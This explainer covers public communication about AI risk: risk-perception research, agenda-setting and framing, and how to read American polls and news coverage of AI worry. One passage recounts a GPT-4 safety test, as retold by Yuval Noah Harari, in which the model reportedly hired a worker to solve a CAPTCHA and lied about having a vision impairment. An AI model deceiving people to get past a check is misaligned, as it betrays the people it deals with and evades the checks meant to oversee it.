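# Public communication about AI risk: surveys, news coverage, and explainer series that test common fears

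## Public worry about AI and the basic ideas used to study it

Public communication about AI risk is the effort to inform, warn or reassure people about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. Journalists, researchers, AI companies, governments and campaign groups all take part. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them. Social scientists study where such worry comes from and what changes it, largely with ideas they developed decades ago for nuclear power, chemical pollution and election news. One format for this communication is the explainer series, a set of linked articles, videos or episodes that each explain what researchers know about one question or fear.

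### Immediate harms and existential risk

Fears about AI differ greatly in scale. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as job loss, fraud, bias and false information. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future.

Researchers had written about existential risk for years before it became a mainstream news subject on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind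 and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, noted that the question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the end of that autumn.

Some critics thought this attention was misplaced. That June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. Price replied with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this rule, anyone who wants to set existential risk aside carries a heavier burden of proof than someone who wants to take it seriously. A well-known weakness of the rule is that it could justify almost any precaution against a terrible enough outcome, however far-fetched. Price answered that experts' probability estimates for AI are far from tiny.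 But experts disagree about those probabilities, so the rule cannot settle how worried anyone should be. Price also saw no need to choose between present and future risks, because regulators will have to deal with both.

### What "worry" can mean

A person who says they are worried about AI may mean that they believe some harm is likely, that AI frightens them, or that they think the government should act. Any one of these can be true without the others.

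*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, a workplace study, defines perceived risk as a worker's own judgment of how likely AI is to replace them and how bad that would be. "AI anxiety" is a general emotional response, which a worker can have without having judged the risk to their own occupation. People can also dread something they consider improbable. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which inspires great dread although people put its probability fairly low. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire on perceived threats from AI, treats seeing a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear, so people can see a threat and stay calm.

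The third meaning appears in a classic study of election news, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. McCombs and Shaw (1972) asked voters, "What are you most concerned about these days?" and explained in the same question that they meant the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, so a voter could answer "taxes" without feeling afraid.

Surveys about AI rarely distinguish between these meanings. Concern, as pollsters measure it, is how worried a person says they are about AI, either in their own life or for society (and the two differ). Only a belief about the size of a risk can be accurate or inaccurate in a straightforward way. Calibration is how closely that belief matches the best available evidence, so a person can become better calibrated and still feel just as frightened.

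### Dread and unfamiliarity

Risk analysts usually define the size of a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, but most people's fears follow a different pattern. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tells the reporters Broad and Metz (2026) that people wrongly think of airliners as more dangerous than cars.

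The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the standard explanation in *Perception of risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as whether the harm was fatal, new or under the person's control. The ratings clustered along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when people see a harm as uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk," is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread was more closely related than unfamiliarity to how risky people judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

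A person who minds whether a risk is voluntary, or whether it could kill thousands at once, cares about something real that multiplying the risk's probability by its severity leaves out, so it would be a mistake to treat these concerns as errors.

Existential risk from AI is at the extreme of both dimensions because everyone would die or lose control together, nobody chose the risk, and nobody has ever observed such an event. A phone scam with a cloned voice ranks much lower because it harms people one at a time, rarely kills, and resembles older frauds. Job loss falls in between because individuals cannot control it, but it is not usually fatal. Hammitt applied the same reasoning to AI in general, calling it "obviously not understood and not under our perceived control."

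People can find a technology unfamiliar and somewhat frightening without considering it very risky. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was the only one rated high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Yet the workers rated generative AI and ordinary web browsing lowest for overall risk, well below malware and the theft of passwords or identities. Across the seven hazards, people who felt more dread also saw more risk, while unfamiliarity was only weakly related to perceived risk. The workers had read a description of tools like ChatGPT, so their ratings reveal little about how they view the risk of human extinction.

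### Agenda-setting, framing and social amplification

Most people learn about large-scale risks from others, especially from the news. Agenda-setting is the news media's influence on which issues the public considers important, through the amount and prominence of their coverage. McCombs and Shaw looked for this influence in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 undecided voters about the main issues and sorted the political content of nine news outlets into the same categories. The correlation between the outlets' emphasis in major stories and the voters' ranking was .967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this did not prove an effect, because they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and both could have been responding to the same events.

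A 2023 *Nature* editorial relied on the agenda-setting claim that talk of AI causing extinction would draw attention away from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich later tested this and found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed alert to immediate harms.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, such as its dangers or its benefits. Most researchers start from the definition in *Framing*, by the political scientist Robert Entman (1993), in which a writer selects some aspects of a subject and makes them more noticeable, thereby promoting a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do. On May 30, 2023, two news outlets put the same item on the agenda but framed it differently. The German broadcaster DW ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), in which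 extinction is the problem and the executives are sources of information about it. The Los Angeles Times opened with nearly the same words, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), but then asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, which makes the executives' motives a second problem.

The social amplification of risk is a broader idea that covers scientists, officials and neighbors as well as the press. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes set off huge public reactions. In their account, an accident or a discovery sends out signals, which are passed on by "stations" such as the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, news media, activist groups and friends. Each station drops some signals, strengthens others and adds interpretations. People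 then act on what reaches them, and their actions have further consequences. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it brought stricter regulation, cut the use of reactors worldwide and hardened opposition to nuclear power. The same process can also weaken the public response to a risk, which Kasperson and colleagues called attenuation. Their examples included indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, serious hazards that drew little public interest.

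One AI example comes from a safety test of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that the model had hired a human worker online to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots out, and had lied to the worker about having a vision impairment. One host called the story terrifying. Harari repeated it on *The Daily Show*, where the audience gasped, and in a *New York Times* opinion piece. These retellings reached more people than the transcripts of the test. The science writer Amanda Gefter went back to the transcripts for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) and judged the retold version "wildly misleading."

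"Amplification" need not mean exaggeration. Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, and they thought strong public reactions sometimes correct expert assessments that are too narrow. Finding out whether a reaction is out of proportion requires examining the evidence for that particular harm.

### How a survey experiment works

Correlations like the one from Chapel Hill don't show what caused what. To find out, researchers can run a survey experiment, in which they randomly give people different texts so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts.

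Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers randomly assign 3,000 adults to three groups of 1,000. One group reads an alarming article about AI fraud, another reads a reassuring article of the same length, and the control group reads about gardening. Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 0 to 10. The averages are as follows.

| Group | Average worry (0–10) | Difference from control |
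|---|---|---|
| Alarming article | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Reassuring article | 5.5 | −0.1 |
| Control (gardening) | 5.6 | – |

Random assignment matters because people who choose to read alarming articles may already be more worried. In groups this large, random assignment distributes anxious and relaxed people about evenly, so the article is the only systematic difference between the groups.

Without the control group as a baseline, the researchers would see a gap of 0.6 points between readers of the two articles but could not tell whether one article had raised worry or the other had lowered it. The control group's score of 5.6 shows that nearly all of the gap comes from the alarming article. A control group also accounts for outside events. If a major hack made the news on the day of the study, it would raise worry equally in all three groups, and the differences between them would remain.

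A difference of half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is hard to compare with a result on a scale from 1 to 4. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the effect size is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.2, a randomly chosen reader of the alarming article would be more worried than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the article had no effect.

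The estimates also have a margin of error due to chance. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 points for the alarming article and from about −0.3 to +0.1 for the reassuring one. The second range includes zero, so the researchers cannot conclude that the reassuring article calmed readers, but they cannot rule out a slight calming effect either.

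An average rise of half a point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one reader in ten moved by five points. Participants also read the article because the researchers asked them to, and answered minutes later. Outside a study, most people would scroll past it or forget it. Researchers can't tell whether greater concern is better calibrated without knowing whether readers had underestimated or overestimated the risk.

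### What an explainer series is

An explainer series starts from a question people already have, such as whether a fraudster could use AI to imitate a daughter's voice on the phone. An episode on that fear would cover how voice cloning works, how often such frauds happen, how reliable the figures are, and what a family can do.

Other people who write about the same fraud have different jobs from an explainer's makers. A news reporter needs an event, such as an arrest or a large theft, and moves on when the next one comes. A fact-checker gives a verdict on a public claim, such as a senator's statement that voice scams have tripled. An advocacy group wants a result, such as a law that makes phone companies liable, and picks its evidence to win support. An explainer's makers can end an episode by reporting that nobody knows the answer.

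Newspapers, campaigners and AI companies all publish explainers, and the format does not make any of them neutral. The makers set an agenda by choosing which fears get an episode, and they frame each fear by choosing its title. Even if every sentence were accurate, a series with nine episodes on extinction and one on fraud would give its audience the impression that extinction matters more.

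## How to read a survey of worry about AI

In a March 2026 poll, 80% of American adults said they were concerned about AI. In June, another pollster found that 52% were more concerned than excited, and in September a third found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. The pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer options. Those differences, rather than a halving of worry in six months, probably explain most of the gap.

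The 80% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports on telephone interviews. The 52% comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked nearly the same question since 2021. The 39% comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. Three weeks later, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Two more autumn polls asked about the pace of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers one, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers the other, which was conducted by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

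| Poll, 2026 | U.S. adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23 | 1,397 | How concerned they are about AI, on four steps | 80% very or somewhat concerned, 18% not so or not at all |
| Pew Research Center, June 22–28 | 3,488 | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
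| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times, four days to September 20 | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive, the rest unsure or no answer |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
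| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times, October | Not stated | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### What the answer options do

Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you about AI" and offered four answers, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all." More than half of the 80% counted as concerned (42 points) said "somewhat," so the figure includes people with only mild worries. On a separate question, 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. Since 80 and 35 add up to 115, at least 15% of adults must have said they were both concerned and excited.

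Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. They say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Someone who is somewhat concerned and just as excited counts toward Quinnipiac's 80% but not Pew's 52%. If most of the 37% who told Pew "equally" would have told Quinnipiac "somewhat concerned," the two polls found much the same opinions. "Equally" is also the only answer Pew offers to people with no strong feelings either way.

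A checklist gives an even lower figure. About a week after Quinnipiac finished, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select all the words on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. 47% selected "concerned," 54% "cautious," and 38% "skeptical." People with a mild worry could choose a milder word instead of "concerned."

Whether a question offers a middle option matters just as much. The ABC poll had effectively no middle option, since its two sides add up to 99%. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which offered one, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said it does more harm and 9% said more good. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix.

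The Reuters poll also found 39% negative, but half its respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Ipsos conducted both this poll and the ABC poll, which found 57% negative, so the gap isn't due to different polling firms. If everyone who gave Reuters an opinion would have given ABC the same one, the undecided half would have supplied the remaining 18 points of "bad" and 31 points of "good" in the ABC poll. That suggests people without a firm view lean in favor of AI when a pollster makes them choose. This estimate is rough because the samples and wordings also differed, but it is a reason not to assume that the undecided are secretly worried.

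Offering "not sure" as an answer does not always change the main result. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% were not sure about the pace of AI, yet 63% thought it too quick, nearly the same as the 64% in the AP-NORC poll. The share who thought the pace was about right differed more, at 19% in the Pew survey and 27% in the AP-NORC poll.

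### What the words in the question do

People answer about whatever the question brings to mind. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," and 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. That April, 48% did in a poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023). Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile, but its own poll also offered more answer options and used a different sample. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two wordings, so the effect of wording can't be isolated. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, which invites them to think of a chatbot they may have used. In December 2025, 41% said good and 40% said bad.

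Policy questions need the same care, because "slow," "pause" and "stop" are different proposals. It would be wrong to report any of the three polls below as showing that Americans want AI stopped. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. A Politico poll that week, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that 48% supported a pause and 31% supported carrying on. CBS found very little support for stopping altogether, partly because most people expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States had to compete with China.

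### One fear, measured several ways

The share of Americans who fear that AI will cause human extinction can be 4% or 63%, depending on the question. ABC's pollsters asked people to rate the risk of each item on a list of possible consequences of AI. Extinction came last, with 33% saying the risk was high. Hacking of secure computer systems came first (73%), followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%).

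A Politico poll a month earlier asked people to choose among degrees of risk. Of 2,064 adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* added these together and reported that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. That figure depends on counting the "moderate" group. Without that group, the total is 37%, fairly close to ABC's 33%.

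"High risk" also has no fixed probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably call that a high risk, given what is at stake, but call a 5% chance of rain low. So ABC's figure doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. Asking people for a number has a different problem, because the answer can depend on how they enter it. The research group AI Impacts got different probabilities from sliders than from buttons.

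Answers also depend on whether the question sets a deadline. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, with no deadline, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities did set deadlines, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. Comparing that 9% from 2023 with ABC's 33% from 2026 can't show a trend, because the first question had a ten-year limit and the second had none. Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI while 42% picked nuclear war.

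A survey's list of dangers also limits which worries people can report. Annenberg's list in June and July included personal privacy and children's safety online, and more people expected AI to have a negative effect on these (69% and 61%) than on jobs (58%). Neither appears among the risks that ABC reported. A producer who picked episode topics from ABC's ranking alone could miss two of the public's most common fears.

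### Their own life and society

The ABC poll's headline finding was that 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally and 49% thought it was bad. The share answering "bad" dropped by only eight points between the two questions, which can look like a reversal because the drop crosses the halfway mark. The two personal answers add up to 99%, so even people whose lives AI hardly affects must nearly all have answered "good" or "bad".

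The gap between personal and social concern is much wider for jobs. Large majorities expect AI to reduce employment whatever the wording:

- 65% told CBS News (2026) in May that AI would decrease the number of jobs available in the country.
- 70% told Quinnipiac that it would reduce job opportunities.
- 71% told Pew that it would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.
- 79% told Gallup that it would reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years.

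Yet only 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. The household falls between the two. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports that in June, 53% of Americans worried that AI could cost someone in their home a job.

Before comparing two percentages, a reader has to check which group each one describes. Annenberg's finding that 29% of respondents worried about their own work is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's similar figure, because it is a share of all adults, including the 30% who had no job. Among those who were working, the share is 29 ÷ 70, or about 41%. Annenberg's question was also about losing a job or having hours cut, which is easier to fear than the obsolescence Quinnipiac asked about.

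Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, thought people were more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. That may be true, but the answers do not show that people are deceiving themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. A household often has more than one worker, so worry about the household should be more common than worry about oneself. People also know their own work firsthand but learn about the national labor market largely from the news.

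The share of workers concerned about their own jobs is lower, but it is rising. Quinnipiac found that it was 21% in April 2025 and 30% a year later.

A similar gap appears when surveys ask about AI's risks in general, not just its effect on jobs. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% thought it was for the average American. Neither figure measures personal worry, because respondents weren't rating the risk to themselves. But the gap does suggest that people associate "society" with harms that no single person suffers, such as damage to elections or to trust in the news.

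### Worry, priority and daily life

A person can be very concerned about AI and still care more about paying the rent. Polls that ask about one subject at a time can't show this, because respondents can call every subject important without ranking them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Most also said that limiting environmental harm and growing the economy were highly important.

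Pollsters learn more when they make people choose between two goals than when they ask about one alone. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of other countries. CBS found that most Americans wanted the country to develop AI faster than China, but did not report making them choose between goals. The same person could want both safety and a lead over China, and put safety first only when a pollster made them choose.

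The strictest test of how much priority people give AI is an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is. To name AI, respondents have to think of it unaided and choose it over problems like prices, health care and immigration. McCombs and Shaw used a question of this kind in Chapel Hill. The AI polls in the table ask about AI by name, so they can't establish where it ranks. A poll could find that 80% of people are concerned about AI even if very few would name it unprompted.

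How much people worry about AI in daily life is different from how concerned they say they are about a particular risk. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked how much, in their daily lives, people worried about AI's negative effects on their own life and on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. In a YouGov poll around the same time, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could have read YouGov's question as asking how probable extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Many respondents may have meant that extinction would be terrible.

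The 72% figure is more than three years old and may well be too high for 2026. Quinnipiac's and Pew's later questions cannot update it, since they measure how people feel about AI when an interviewer brings it up. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), found the same imbalance across the field. In a database that includes 189 public opinion surveys, the vast majority of questions dealt with what people think about AI, and few with what they feel or do.

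### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters interview a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different result. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people. For the 57% of ABC's 2,545 respondents who thought AI bad for society:

- 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451
- 0.2451 ÷ 2,545 = 0.0000963
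- the square root of 0.0000963 is 0.0098
- 1.96 × 0.0098 = 0.019, or about 2 percentage points

If sampling were the only source of error, the true share would probably lie between 55% and 59%. ABC asked some questions of only half the sample, and for these the margin of error is 2.8 points. Halving the sample widens the margin by about 40%, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

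Polls rarely use simple random samples. If too few young people respond, pollsters give more weight to those who did, which makes the estimate less precise. The design effect measures this loss. Annenberg's was 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 790 people (1,320 ÷ 1.67). Without this adjustment, the margin of error would be at most 2.7 points, but Annenberg correctly reported 3.48. Quinnipiac's margin of 3.3 points for 1,397 people also includes the design effect. A pollster who leaves it out will appear more precise than one who includes it.

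Changes between polls and results for subgroups have wider margins of error than results for a poll's full sample. The Straits Times reported that 39% saw a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 people in September and about as many in August, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points even before any design effect, so chance alone could have produced the rise. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who were very concerned ranged from 31% in the oldest generation to 39% among millennials and baby boomers, but each generation is only a fraction of the 1,397 people polled, so differences of that size mean little.

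The formula also assumes that everyone had a known chance of selection, which is true of Quinnipiac's randomly dialed phone numbers but not of many online polls. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), researchers surveyed 5,154 adults through a market research company. They set quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region, then reweighted the answers to match the population. This can work well only if panel members resemble people of the same age, education and so on who don't join panels. The two groups may differ in their views on AI, since panel members like doing things online. Interviewing more panel members would not correct for any such difference.

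A survey of a website's own readers is not designed to represent the country. California Insider reported that 88% of its readers agreed AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it. Readers who answer are likely to be those with strong feelings, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

A poll's margin of error doesn't include the effects of wording, question order or the answers offered. Ipsos (2026) notes in its April poll for ABC and The Washington Post that sampling error is "not the only cause of differences in polls." In this case the other causes are much larger. ABC's 57% has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, but the Reuters poll, which had a large undecided share, came out 18 points lower.

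### Reading a trend

The safest way to track changes in worry is to follow one pollster's question over several years. Pew's figures for "more concerned than excited" are as follows.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
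| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026 in Pew Research Center's surveys, but the whole rise took place in about eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the extinction statement made headlines. Overall concern has been level since, so citing only the 2021 and 2026 figures is accurate but misleading. (The 2021 question described AI in slightly different words, but the figure hardly changed when Pew dropped that description.) Among adults under 30, concern kept climbing, and in 2026 it reached a majority, 55%, for the first time.

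Other questions show a different trend. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. Napolitan's respondents were evenly divided in June 2023, favored AI by 20 points in July 2025 and were evenly divided again that December. A writer can therefore report a sharp turn against AI by starting in 2025, or almost no change by starting in 2023. Pew's results may not show this temporary improvement because its question measures the balance of two feelings, and a person can come to expect more good from AI while remaining just as uneasy.

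A total can also stay level while people change their minds in both directions. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, about the same as for how often they said they used AI (0.66). Most people seem to have a real opinion about AI, but many gave a somewhat different answer the second time. Annenberg did find a large shift on another subject in the same survey, with opposition to new data centers nearby rising from 49% to 61%.

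### Comparing countries

Worry about AI varies by country, and American levels are not typical of the world. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India were often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. Most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in their jobs within the next few years, though a sizable minority in many countries worried about it.

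Comparing countries properly requires asking people in each one the same questions at the same time. Google paid for one such survey, in which Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries between September 22 and October 10, 2025. With about 1,000 people per country, two national figures near 50% have to differ by more than 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

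Even a large gap between two countries may have causes other than a difference in worry. An online survey misses people without internet access, who are a much bigger share of the population in India than in Germany, so its Indian respondents are more likely than Indians overall to be urban, educated and used to technology. Translation can also change the question. The French word *concerné* looks like "concerned" but usually means "affected," so a careless translator could ask people whether AI affects their lives. Comparing how two countries rank several fears is safer than comparing the percentage worried in each.

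### Who pays for a poll, and what headlines make of it

Companies and campaign groups commission polls because the results are useful to them. Google, for example, sells AI products, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. In a survey published by the institute (Future of Life Institute, 2025), nearly three-quarters of Americans supported "slow, heavily regulated development" of advanced AI. That phrase combines two policies, so the figure alone does not show how many people wanted slow development and how many wanted only regulation.

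Independent polls can help check the results of polls sponsored by campaigners. On regulation, the results agree. In 2026, 74% of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll and 68% in an Annenberg poll said the government was doing too little. Support for slowing down was lower in the Reuters poll, at 55%, though many of the remaining respondents had no opinion. The sponsor's name is a reason to look up a poll's questions, which many sponsors publish. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, also gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, wider than the 3.1 points from the simple formula.

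Journalists can distort a sound poll even when its sponsor does not. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on a May 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI *could* threaten civilization. The headline omitted "could" and so presented a possibility as a forecast.

In 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The headline of Birnbaum's Bloomberg story, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, left out the comparison with good. The story also called the rise from 44% to 55% "an 11% increase," but it was a rise of 11 percentage points, or 25%. Most of the rise came from a 7-point fall in the share without an opinion, while the share expecting more good fell by 4 points.

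Talking Points Memo instead inferred emotion from belief. It took Politico's 63% as a sign of deep negative feeling about AI, "ranging from hate to fear." But Politico had asked people how large the risk was, and some of those who answered "moderate" may have felt no fear.

Headlines like these could themselves add to the worry that pollsters measure. People sometimes adopt an opinion because they believe most others hold it, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. A published poll can have this effect only if it differs from what readers already assumed. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while the measured share was 9%. Many readers would have learned from an accurate report of that poll that fewer people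 shared this fear than they had supposed, but a headline announcing 63% would have led them to believe that more people did.

It would take a survey experiment to show whether news about a worried public changes anyone's own opinion. Pew's trend offers only a hint. After concern jumped in 2023, three years of such headlines followed, and overall concern stayed between 50% and 52%. If the headlines did raise concern, something else lowered it by about as much.

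## What news coverage says about AI risk and how far it moves worry

News stories about the dangers of AI deal mostly with jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and manipulation, and much less with extinction. It is hard to tell whether these stories make people more worried, because people who follow the news closely differ in many ways from people who don't, and a frightening event can cause both the coverage and the worry.

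### Which risks the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched a worldwide news database for 40 AI-related terms and downloaded 31,252 English-language articles published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described an effect of AI, summarize the harmful effects, and assign each to one of seven categories. On a test sample of 300 harms, its categories closely matched the researchers' own. Two-thirds of the articles described an effect of AI, and about three in five of those, or 12,385 articles, described a harmful one.

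The table gives the share of these articles that described each of four kinds of harm. One article could describe several.

| Kind of harm | South Africa | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 44.6% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks | 32.5% | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
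| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| Misinformation | 18.9% | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% |

The other three categories were the failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems, threats to privacy and security, and people's overreliance on AI. The first includes extinction, but also much smaller problems, such as chatbots with safeguards that users can easily get around. This category was most common in Israel, where it appeared in 21.4% of articles.

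Privacy and security came second to last overall. Yet in the 2026 Annenberg poll, more Americans expected AI to harm privacy than expected it to harm jobs. The comparison is loose, because the poll came about two years after the last of these articles and people worried about their personal data long before ChatGPT. But it suggests that people can worry about a danger even when it isn't prominent in news about AI.

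Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, and the two groups often wrote about different victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and Google's Gemini picturing America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly matched to a carjacking suspect. Someone making an episode on AI bias should therefore expect viewers to have at least two different problems in mind.

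In coverage of failures and dangerous abilities, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, and left-leaning ones about unreliable chatbots. On social and economic harms, though, the widest gap was between right-leaning outlets (25.7%) and center-right ones (40.2%). Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so a few prolific websites could account for much of the difference.

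Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so their collection underrepresents newspapers that charge readers. Nine of their 40 search terms came from a database of AI failures, which probably skewed the collection toward harms.

### Cautionary stories and a gloomy press

A news story can also teach a lesson about AI without listing any risks. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, looked for these lessons in 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to two or three keywords. Human readers who checked a sample judged 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's at least moderately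 relevant.

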